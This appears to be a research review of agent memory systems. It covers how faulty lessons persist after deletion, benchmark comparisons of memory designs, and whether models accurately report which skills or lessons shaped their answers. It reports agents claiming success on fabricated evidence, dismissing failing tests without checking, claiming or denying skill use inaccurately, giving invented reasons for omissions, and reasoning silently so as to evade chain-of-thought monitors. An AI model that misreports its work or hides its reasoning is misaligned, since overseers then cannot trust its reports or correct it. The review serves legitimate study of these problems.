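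In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. The strongest models did no better. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the error in 95.2% of these stages and GPT-6 Astra in 95.6%. Failing to notice was the main obstacle, since agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it. Unnoticed errors also harmed later work. Agents built the new behaviour correctly in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failure.

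Even when an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed almost half the time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) suggests this is because the agent bases its tests on its own reading of the specification, so they don't catch its misreadings.

Even a failing test often had no effect. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of these explanations may have been right, because 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

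A wrong diagnosis can also waste the rest of a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that command-line coding agents that started fixing the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. A memory system that accepts such a claim would store the run as an example to follow. Models differ in how often they report gaps in their work. In *Multi-step SWE*, two Claude models did so in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

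FeatureArc suggests a better test of whether vague feedback causes wrong reflections. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of feedback: the user explains how to fix a failed stage, points out the faulty behaviour, says only whether the stage passed, or says nothing. They tested only the last. Researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks at the other three levels and check the diagnosis each agent writes. This would vary the feedback without also changing the task.

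## Can an error outlast the lesson that carried it?

A developer who finds a wrong reflection in an agent's memory can delete it. By then the agent may have acted on it many times, and if the system also stores trajectories, the records of those runs remain. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the mistake can return through these records. They call this error reproduction. It requires a model to write the mistake down again in a new lesson, whereas in error propagation an agent repeats a mistake from an item it retrieves.

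For an error to outlast its lesson, three things have to happen. First, an agent reads a faulty lesson and acts on it. Second, the system stores the trajectory. Third, a model later draws a new lesson from that trajectory, perhaps along with others like it, and the new lesson contains the same mistake. The model can repeat the mistake without seeing the old lesson.

### A needless trip to the sink

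Suppose a household agent has washed food in some tasks and heated it in others. A model summarizes all these runs together and writes the rule "Rinse food in the sink before heating it". The rule is wrong, because the heating tasks don't require clean food. The store then changes as follows:

| Event | Lessons in the store | New runs in the store |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the faulty rule | "Rinse food in the sink before heating it" | None |
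| The agent reads the rule and heats an egg, a potato and an apple | The same rule | Three successes, each with a trip to the sink |
| A developer deletes the rule | None | The same three successes |
| A model looks for what the successes have in common | "Take food to the sink, then to the microwave" | The same three successes |

The rule has been deleted, but three successful runs still include the detour, so the agent might copy it from them even without a new lesson. The detour wastes only a few steps on a short task, but it could push the agent past its step limit on a long one.

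Mild errors are the most likely to return this way. If the rule had made every run fail, the system would have stored three failures, and a model that diagnosed them correctly would have written a warning against rinsing. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) concludes that checking whether a lesson helped on its original task is not enough to keep a growing memory reliable.

Wang and colleagues also state the limits of deletion formally. If $S$ is the set of stored lessons, $M$ the set of stored trajectories and $R$ the set of lessons someone deletes, then

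$$S_{\text{after}} = S_{\text{before}} \setminus R, \qquad M_{\text{after}} = M_{\text{before}}$$

Lessons derived from a deleted one also stay, unless $R$ includes them. This follows from what deletion means, but it doesn't show that errors return in practice. The system may never retrieve the old runs, the model may recognize the detour as unnecessary, or a filter may reject the new lesson.

### Storing runs, lessons, both, or neither for long

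The researchers compared four memory designs:

- Trajectory memory stores past runs and shows the agent the relevant ones.
- Abstraction memory shows the agent stored lessons instead.
- Joint memory shows it both.
- Anti-Persistence, their own design, stores only trajectories. Before a task, a model can turn the relevant ones into temporary guidance, which the system discards afterwards.

Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use the past runs. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or have a model extract useful patterns of action from successes, write a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. After a warm-up period, it usually looks up the ten most similar past tasks and gives each option $\mu$ the score

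$$\hat{r}_\mu + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $n_\mu$ is the number of those tasks on which the system used the option, and $\hat{r}_\mu$ is the average reward, with more weight on recent and similar tasks. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The second term favours options with few trials. Suppose warnings led to success on two of two tasks, and unchanged runs led to success on three of four equally weighted tasks. Warnings score 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49 and unchanged runs score 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13, so the system writes warnings.

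Wang and colleagues tested the designs in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science experiments. Over ten rounds, each agent attempted 50 training tasks per round and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives the percentage solved after the last round, averaged over the three environments and three repetitions:

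| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

In seven of the nine settings, agents that stored lessons, alone or with trajectories, did worse than agents that stored only trajectories. But agents that stored only lessons beat agents without memory in all nine, so the title "More Memory, Worse Agents" overstates the results. Adding lessons to trajectories lowered Llama's score by about 10 points and Qwen's by nearly 5, but raised Gemma's by 2.4. All designs had the same limit on text per task, so lessons may have done harm partly by taking space from trajectories.

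Temporary guidance gave the best result in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions involve Gemma, and the margins are small. In ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 98.0% of tasks and Anti-Persistence 97.3%, a difference of about one task in 134. In ScienceWorld, joint memory led 56.3% to 54.1%, a difference of between one and two tasks in 60.

Llama's ScienceWorld results may include technical failures. With joint memory, the agent averaged 1.15 model calls per task, with a standard deviation of 0.86 across the three repetitions. At least one repetition must therefore have averaged less than one call per task, so unless the count is wrong, some tasks ended before the model did anything. The same is true of abstraction memory. Without Llama's ScienceWorld results, the averages are 57.7% for trajectories, 52.7% for lessons and 54.6% for both, so the main pattern doesn't depend on them.

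Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found a similar difference in ALFWorld. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, they report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the past runs in its prompt, and between 58% and 85% with lessons from several systems. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with lessons from ACE, scoring 74%, compared with 66% with all past runs.

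### Keeping the guidance or discarding it

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, including its choice of guidance for each task. To test discarding by itself, Wang and colleagues built a version that saves the guidance for later retrieval. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model and environment | Discarded | Kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
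| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |

With the guidance kept, Llama scored slightly below the 29.3% it achieved in ALFWorld without any memory. Qwen lost only four or five of the 134 tasks there. The comparison doesn't include Gemma, the model that had benefited from storing lessons alongside trajectories.

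This is the study's strongest evidence against storing lessons, but it doesn't show that errors reproduce. Guidance for heating an egg may simply mislead an agent that has to find two pillows. Both versions also keep their trajectories, which can bring back old mistakes. If most of the harm came from the trajectories, discarding the lessons would probably have made less difference.

Another WebShop test shows that stored skills can do harm even when the set is fixed. GPT-5.5 screened new skills before they entered abstraction memory, which raised Qwen's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the screened skills to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. No new skill could enter that layer, so the drop can't have come from a growing stock of faulty skills. The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for either change.

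### Correct and incorrect skills

Wang and colleagues tested whether the content of a skill matters by having GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks. Both skills in a pair covered the same kind of task, but one contained a correct procedural rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

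The paired skills had the same scope, so if the 20-point gap is real, the most likely explanation is their content. The percentages correspond to about 7 successful tasks with no skills, 12 with correct skills and 6 with incorrect ones. The paper doesn't give task-by-task results, but McNemar's test, described earlier, can still show how strong the evidence could be. In the best case, six tasks succeeded only with the correct skill and none succeeded only with the incorrect one, which gives $p = 0.03$. If even one task succeeded only with the incorrect skill, $p$ rises to 0.07. The gain from correct skills over no skills can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because even five changes in the same direction give $p = 0.06$.

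The agent solved one fewer task with the incorrect skills, which is no evidence of harm. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested unchanged memory systems on questions about past conversations and found that between 2% and 11% of outcomes changed, which would be one to three tasks in 30. The test of incorrect skills was also unlikely to detect harm, because the agent solved only about seven tasks without skills, so there were few that a bad skill could make it fail.

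The experiment ends before reproduction could begin. GPT-5.5 wrote the skills in advance, and nobody drew new lessons from the runs they influenced.

### Faulty lessons and their descendants

The direct evidence that errors reproduce comes from an audit of agents' stored lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks for which they had retrieved it than on the other test tasks. They then looked at its descendants, the lessons that a model drew from runs in which the agent had the earlier lesson in its prompt. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama in ALFWorld.

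A flag is weak evidence that a lesson is wrong. The audit covered lessons that agents had retrieved for at least three test tasks. If every task has a 50% chance of success, a harmless lesson retrieved for three tasks has a 50% chance of being flagged, because one success or none is enough to trigger a flag.

A lesson and its descendant can also both get flags when no mistake was inherited. If tasks with two objects are harder than tasks with one, for example, a lesson about two-object tasks and a descendant about the same type of task will both tend to get flags, because agents retrieve them for hard tasks. The two lessons may also have been in the same prompt, in which case a single failure counts against both.

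Wang and colleagues call the audit descriptive and write that it can't establish cause. They don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the detailed logs. Nobody compared the wording of parent and descendant lessons to see whether both contained the same mistake.

The paper's mathematics doesn't fill this gap. It gives the probability that one round of lesson-writing adds a flagged lesson with a flagged parent as

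$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

where $q$ is the chance that the source runs involved a flagged lesson, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson then deserves a flag, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 18%. But if 40% of all new lessons deserved a flag regardless of their parents, the result would be the same. The formula identifies three places where a developer could intervene, and Wang and colleagues state that $\alpha$ is neither a causal effect nor a growth rate.

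### When old lessons shape new ones directly

There is better evidence for a shorter route, in which the model reads the old lessons while it writes new ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write lessons from a stream of abstract grid puzzles. The examples and their order stayed the same in every condition, so earlier lessons couldn't affect the source material. The researchers changed only what the model could see or do when it updated its memory:

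| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original examples and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that the old lessons had made the new ones worse. The scores don't show whether particular mistakes passed from one lesson to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual claims through an agent's repeatedly rewritten notes. Some false claims survived even after the agent saw evidence against them, but the analysis covers only one run.

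Allowing the model to delete lessons also helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so an error doesn't always outlast its source. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's notes on a building game included the belief that it had to throw towers into place. Erasing every mention of this belief significantly raised the agent's score for the tallest tower. Removing every mention may have been important, because a deletion often misses copies.

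*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains in six memory systems after someone deletes or corrects an item, or after a tool the item depends on changes. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items, including summaries and skills derived from the original, stayed available to the agent. Systems often can't trace these items because summarizing can destroy the record of where information came from (*Always-On Agents*, 2026).

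A memory derived from a faulty record isn't necessarily wrong. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faulty records in 150 test cases. They found that 141 of 143 derived memories had at least one other source, though their check didn't require that source to support the whole memory. Their repair method deleted the faulty records and repeated the affected steps, which corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases. When the agent answered again from the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected cases failed. Repeating most of the original steps reduced this failure rate to 7.1%.

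These repeated failures don't prove that the error survived, because most of the problem came from outdated records, and deleting an outdated record doesn't supply the current information. *StateWise* (2026) also reports that removing a corrupted record reduced harmful actions but left agents without information they needed for the task.

### An experiment that would settle the mechanism

A test of error reproduction needs two agents that differ only in whether they once read the faulty lesson. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used this design for secrets. One agent received an invented code, which the system copied into a summary before deleting the original record, while a matched agent never received the code. Qwen2.5-7B produced the code in about two-thirds of cases with earlier exposure and in none without it, so the exposure must have been responsible. *Lessons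 from Luck* (2026) applies similar controls to one step in this process. A model writes a lesson about a run whose outcome the researchers assigned by chance, and later readers have the same evidence and differ only in the memory item they receive.

For error reproduction, researchers could give one group of household agents the rule about rinsing food and a second group a harmless rule of the same length. Both groups would attempt the same heating tasks. The researchers would then delete both rules and have the same model write new lessons from each group's runs. Judges who didn't know which group a lesson came from would look for the rinsing rule. The effect is

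$$\Pr(\text{rinsing rule returns} \mid \text{agents had read it}) - \Pr(\text{rinsing rule appears} \mid \text{agents had not})$$

If the rule appeared in 25% of the first group's repetitions and 5% of the second's, about 50 repetitions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Each repetition would need its own runs, because lessons from the same runs are not independent evidence.

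The stored runs also need a check for quotations of the deleted lesson. Agents often write down their reasoning, and a trajectory might contain the sentence "My notes say to rinse food first". Deleting the lesson would then leave a copy of the rule in the trajectory, and the model could repeat it without inferring anything from the agent's actions. Running the comparison again with the reasoning removed would show whether the actions alone are enough to pass on the error.

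Finally, new agents would read the resulting lessons and attempt further tasks, again alongside a control group. If they made more trips to the sink than the control group, the mistake would have affected behaviour after the original rule was gone. Repeating the cycle would show whether the rule becomes more common or dies out. The rule can spread only if each faulty lesson leads, on average, to more than one new faulty lesson before someone removes it.

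## Do agents report correctly which lessons they used?

A developer who suspects that an old rule still affects an agent could ask the agent which lessons it used. Some agents volunteer this, as in Zhao and colleagues' refund example, where the agent gave a lesson as its reason for not opening the order. Stated use, meaning the agent's claim that it used a stored item, is easy to collect, while measuring reliance requires a matching run without the item. The claim can replace that run only if it usually agrees with the run's result.

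Hu and colleagues examined this question in July 2026, using ready-made skills instead of lessons from experience. Twelve models attempted 300 logic problems, and six of them also attempted 283 competition mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, each with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

Each logic problem gives facts and one-way rules about invented creatures and asks whether a statement is true. In one, Alex is a numpus, and a chain of rules leads from being a numpus to being loud. The problems also contain false trails that end in the opposite answer. The correct skill, Forward Chaining, is to start from the known facts and apply each rule only in its stated direction. A related skill, Contradiction Checking, is to try to derive the opposite of a proposed answer.

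Every model attempted every problem under seven conditions. The researchers stored the agent's answer, then asked it in a separate turn to sort the supplied skills into those it had used and those it hadn't, and told it not to revise the answer. The last two columns of the table show the averages, in percent, of the published rates for the 12 models on the logic problems.

| Condition | Title shown | Procedure supplied | Answers that changed | Runs with claimed use |
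|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | None | None | – | – |
| Correct | Forward Chaining | Forward chaining | 29 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | Forward Chaining | The same procedure, reworded | 29 | 99 |
| Misleading | Forward Chaining | The same, plus a false rule that allows reasoning backwards | 30 | 100 |
| Name swap | Contradiction Checking | Forward chaining | 28 | 91 |
| Content swap | Forward Chaining | Contradiction checking | 22 | 84 |
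| Irrelevant | Problem Formalization | A procedure that doesn't apply | 23 | 49 |

When given the correct skill, every model claimed to have used it in at least 97% of runs, but the share of answers that changed ranged from 1% for GPT-5-mini to 56% for the two GPT-5.4 models. In mathematics, the six models claimed to have used the correct skill in 87% to 100% of runs, but it changed only 7% to 20% of their answers.

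The mismatch is clearest in Qwen2.5-14B. The correct skill changed 29% of its logic answers and the irrelevant skill changed 31%, but the model reported using the correct skill in every run and the irrelevant one in none. Its reports depended on whether the skill suited the problem, not on whether its answer had changed.

### Title and content

The two swaps test whether an agent responds to a skill's title or to the procedure under it. Only three models gained more than 5 points from the correct skill, so the answer comes mainly from them. These are their scores on the logic problems, in percent:

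| Model | No skill | Correct skill | Right procedure, wrong title | Wrong procedure, right title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 81 | 79 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39 | 88 | 82 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 74 | 73 | 58 |

Nearly all the gain came from the procedure. Without a skill, the GPT-5.4 models did worse than guessing, probably because they followed the false trails, so they had a lot of room to improve. GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used the skill in every run of all three skill conditions, including the one where it gained nothing.

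Qwen2.5-14B was more sensitive to the title. When the right procedure had the wrong title, the model reported using the skill in only 71% of runs, and it failed to report the skill in 26% of the cases where the skill had changed its answer. It may have reasoned forwards, as the procedure instructed, but not reported using the skill because the title "Contradiction Checking" didn't describe that reasoning.

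### Four cases and a score

Reliance and stated use can each be present or absent, which gives four cases:

| | The agent claims use | The agent doesn't claim use |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the skill changes the answer | Acknowledged use | Unacknowledged use |
| Removing the skill doesn't change the answer | Claimed use without effect | Correct denial |

Hu and colleagues call it "silent uptake" when an agent uses a lesson without acknowledging it, and "performative use" when an agent claims to have used a lesson that had no effect. The problem about Alex is an example of silent uptake, because the irrelevant skill changed Qwen2.5-14B's answer but the model listed it as unused.

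To summarise how well claims match reliance, the researchers compute an "Attribution Fidelity Score". Let $n_{11}$ be the number of runs with acknowledged use, $n_{10}$ the number with unacknowledged use and $n_{01}$ the number with claimed use without effect. The score is

$$\frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

which is 1 if the two errors never occur and 0 if the agent never correctly claims use. Suppose that in ten runs there are two cases of acknowledged use, one of unacknowledged use, five of claimed use without effect and two correct denials. The score is 4/(4 + 1 + 5), or 0.4.

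The formula leaves out correct denials, so adding a hundred of them to the example would not raise the score. As a result, a less accurate set of statements can score higher. Qwen2.5-14B's statements about the correct skill disagreed with measured reliance in 71% of runs, compared with 31% for the irrelevant skill, yet it scored 0.45 with the correct skill and 0 with the irrelevant one.

If an agent always claims to have used the skill, its score is $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is its reliance rate, as the researchers note in an appendix. With the correct skill, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.72 and GPT-5-mini 0.01. Both models claimed use every time, so GPT-5.4-mini scored higher because the skill changed its answers more often, not because it reported more accurately.

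### A thousand runs

The researchers also tested whether any sign visible in a single run could identify reliance. They tried the agent's own claim, the phrase "forward chain" in its reasoning, a measure of similarity between the reasoning and the skill, and a language model that read both and judged whether the skill had mattered. They used 3,600 logic runs. Scaled to 1,000 runs, of which about 340 relied on the skill, their rates give roughly these numbers:

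| Sign | Runs flagged | Flagged runs that relied on the skill | Reliant runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims use | 950 | 305 | 35 |
| The reasoning mentions the skill | 70 | 25 | 315 |
| The reasoning resembles the skill | 490 | 155 | 185 |
| A language model judges that it mattered | 760 | 235 | 105 |

About 305 of the 950 claims of use (32%) were right. Since 34% of all runs relied on the skill, a developer who picked runs at random would do about as well. The other signs were right 31% to 37% of the time.

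The table also implies that about 35 of the 50 runs without a claim relied on the skill, which would make a denial a sign of reliance. This may be an artefact. The paper doesn't name the condition behind these figures, and none of the six conditions has an average reliance as high as 34%. The 3,600 runs are all the runs for 12 models and 300 problems, but the main results exclude runs in which a program couldn't read the answer or the claim. If the detector analysis counted unreadable answers as changed and unreadable claims as denials, both numbers would shift in the direction observed.

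The judge's poor result matters because several studies of memory use a model to decide whether an agent used a lesson. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave their judge more evidence by pairing each failed run with a run of the same task without memory. The judge found the first point where the two runs differed and named the cause. Without memory, the agent had solved each of these tasks in all three attempts. The judge traced 184 of 355 failures, or 52%, to a stored item that the agent had followed.

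Even with this comparison, the judge can blame a stored item for a failure that happened by chance. Lee and colleagues reran their agent on tasks it had solved in most runs without memory. It failed 9.7% of the time without memory and 6.5% of the time with the researchers' plain list of lessons. Chance could therefore account for many of the failures with that list, but the judge blamed a stored item for 38 of the 62 it examined. The researchers could measure how often the judge wrongly blames an item by giving it failed runs without memory, paired with lessons the agent had never seen.

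### What an agent means by "used"

An agent that says it used a skill may be telling the truth even if the skill didn't change its answer. It may have followed the procedure step by step and reached the answer it would have reached anyway. Hu and colleagues measured reliance only from final answers, so their measure can't distinguish an agent that followed the skill to the same answer from one that ignored it.

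This problem is clearest in one of their control experiments. Eight models answered all 200 easier logic problems correctly with and without the skill, and all their claims to have used it were counted as claims without effect. The researchers conclude that confusion on hard problems doesn't cause the mismatch. But when the final answer is right in both runs, the skill can't have changed it, so these claims had to be counted that way however closely the agent had followed the procedure.

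The opposite error, in which a model denies using a skill that changed its answer, is also hard to interpret. The irrelevant skill changed 31% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1 point, so almost as many answers became wrong as became right. The extra text may have moved an uncertain model from one guess to the other. If so, the model's statement that it hadn't used the skill was accurate in the ordinary sense of "used", although the comparison counts it as unacknowledged use. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since each condition was run only once.

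The question itself might also encourage agents to say yes, because it lists a skill supplied for the task and claiming to have used it may seem cooperative. The models still claimed use in 98% to 100% of runs when asked for the answer and the claim together. When the skill was irrelevant, six of the 12 models claimed to have used it in 23% of runs or fewer. The other six did so in 68% or more, including GPT-5.4-mini, which did so every time. A habit of saying yes may therefore explain some of the claims, but it can't explain those of all 12 models.

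It would be better to ask agents whether their answer would have been different without the skill, because that is what the experiment measures. They might be no more accurate on this question, but a wrong reply would clearly be an error.

The paper also offers a comparison across proof lengths as evidence. With the misleading skill, the typical model's highest and lowest reliance rates across the five lengths differed by 17 points, while its rate of claimed use hardly changed. With 60 problems at each length, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points if the true reliance rate were 30% throughout, so this comparison adds little. The differences between models, however, are much too large to be due to chance.

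When a skill suited the task, the agents almost always said they had used it. Whatever they meant by "used", their answers were little help to a developer trying to find the runs that would change if the skill were deleted.

It is less certain how far this applies to lessons. The agents did not write these skills themselves, and each received one at a time, with a title it could repeat. A memory agent often reads several lessons at once, some of which it may have written itself, and would have to say which of them mattered. That question is harder, though "all of them" would be a less natural answer to it. Most of the models were also small or old, and even the newest, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, were far from the strongest available by the end of 2026.

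### Teams that name skills they never had

Hu and colleagues also tested teams of agents. On the logic problems, one specialist handled the facts, another the rules and a third the checking, and a fourth agent combined their work into a final answer. Only one specialist received the skill. Removing it changed the team's answer in 1% to 39% of 150 problems, depending on the model. The team then had to name both the skill and the agent that had supplied it.

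Most teams rarely reported correctly which skills they had used. For Qwen2.5-7B, the skill changed the answer in 34% of problems, but the team never identified it in those problems. GPT-5-mini named the right skill and source in 71% of cases, although removing the skill changed only 1% of answers. Even teams that had received no skill usually named a skill or a source. They did so in at least 95% of logic problems for 11 of the 12 models, and in 59% for the other.

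The scoring may overstate these failures. In a printed example, a Qwen2.5-14B team correctly identified the rule specialist as the source but failed because it described the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation" instead of "Forward Chaining". By the same standard, a team that wrote "logical reasoning" after receiving no skills was counted as naming one, though it may only have been describing how it worked. Teams had to list on the form which skills they had used and who supplied each one. The paper doesn't report how many replies were generic descriptions of this kind.

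*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* tests citations, which avoids the ambiguity of the word "skill". Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five numbered passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly written that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the encyclopedia article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a Batman cartoon's plot summary, which now ended with the copied words.

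The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model had answered before the words were added, so it didn't need the altered passage to reach its answer. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. An agent that names a lesson in its explanation may likewise be choosing the text that best matches what it has written. But only a minority of citations moved, and the experiment used a small model.

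### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Besides asking an agent afterwards, a developer could look for the lessons that mattered in the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Research on whether this reasoning reveals what influenced an answer predates agents with large memories. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a biased prompt could sway a model's answer without any mention of the bias in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from 2025, tested models trained to reason at length, with hints slipped into their questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often used a hint without mentioning it, and mentioned the hints they used as little as 25% of the time.

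Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, separated the reasoning from the final answer. Twelve open-weight models received multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint recommended. A keyword search then looked for signs of the hint in both texts:

| Where the keywords occurred | Share of cases |
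|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these signs but would have missed few by reading the reasoning too. The share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The search probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Its keywords include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can occur in ordinary reasoning about a science question, and the reasoning is much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain one by chance. Young also counted every choice of the hinted answer as following the hint, though a model could have made the same mistake without it.

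Where models mentioned the hint varied with its source. When a professor had suggested the answer, models mentioned this in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When the hint came from leaked or unauthorised material, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. Models may be more likely to mention an influence that is considered acceptable.

### Thoughts a model takes for its own

An agent's own reflection differs from a hint because the agent may regard it as its own thinking. In the closest experiment, from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences at the start of a model's private reasoning, and the model continued as though it had written them. They asked the model to list five items, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted sentence was an instruction to leave out one that it otherwise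 almost always included.

Some sentences gave an absurd reason, for example that the model must avoid Einstein because it hates humans. Others gave a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The researchers then asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The percentages cover 50 questions with 100 runs each:

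| Model | Left the item out: absurd reason | Left the item out: plausible reason | Disclosed: absurd reason | Disclosed: plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 56 | 5 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92 | 93 | 18 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 86 | 1 | 14 |

All three models left the item out in more than half of the runs, compared with less than 1% when nothing was inserted. When asked why, they often invented other reasons, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. One model replied that its private reasoning had contained an unprofessional instruction to avoid Einstein, so the models could still see the inserted text at least some of the time.

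The disclosure rates are somewhat too low because the researchers asked the question after every run, including runs in which the model had listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If DeepSeek-R1 disclosed nothing in those runs, its disclosure rate among the runs that did omit the item would rise from 35% to 63% for plausible reasons, but only from 5% to 7% for absurd ones.

Lessons are usually sensible advice, so the results for plausible reasons are more relevant. These results vary too much between models to suggest a single rate for agents, but they show that a model can act on a thought it treats as its own and then explain its action differently.

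These models disclosed too little, while the agents with skills claimed too much. Both could happen if models explain themselves by saying what sounds reasonable in the situation. Using a skill provided for the task sounds reasonable, but leaving out Einstein out of hatred for humans does not. Neither study tested this explanation directly. One test would be to give agents two lessons that affect their decisions equally, one respectable and one embarrassing, and compare how often they mention each.

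### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Newer models may leave more out of their reasoning because they need to write less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published results on this in December 2026. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the same tests.

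According to a news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

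*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links the first ability to better pretraining and some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can strengthen the second ability. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

None of these tests involved a memory of past tasks. But applying a short lesson takes far less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model with these abilities could act on a lesson without writing anything about it. Reasoning that doesn't mention a lesson is therefore only weak evidence that the lesson had no effect.

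## Can the stored text be read as the reason for the agent's later behaviour?

A developer can read the lessons stored in an agent's memory, even though the agent's claims and written reasoning don't reliably show which lessons affected its behaviour. Shinn and colleagues hoped that readable reflections would make agents easier to interpret. A good argument for their view starts from the fact that the model's weights don't change.

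### The argument from fixed weights

Du describes an agent with memory as two functions. One chooses the next action from the current input, the retrieved memory and the agent's goals. The other updates the store:

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the environment's response and $r_t$ any score. Suppose that the weights are fixed and that the environment resets completely between attempts. The first attempt can then affect the second only through the store. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two trajectories and $M$ is the store as it stands between them, then

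$$\Pr(\tau_2 \mid \tau_1, M) = \Pr(\tau_2 \mid M)$$

Someone who has the whole store $M$ learns nothing more about the second attempt from watching the first, so an auditor who reads all of $M$ has seen everything that carried over. Nobody can see everything a model has learned by changing its weights, because that learning is spread over billions of numbers.

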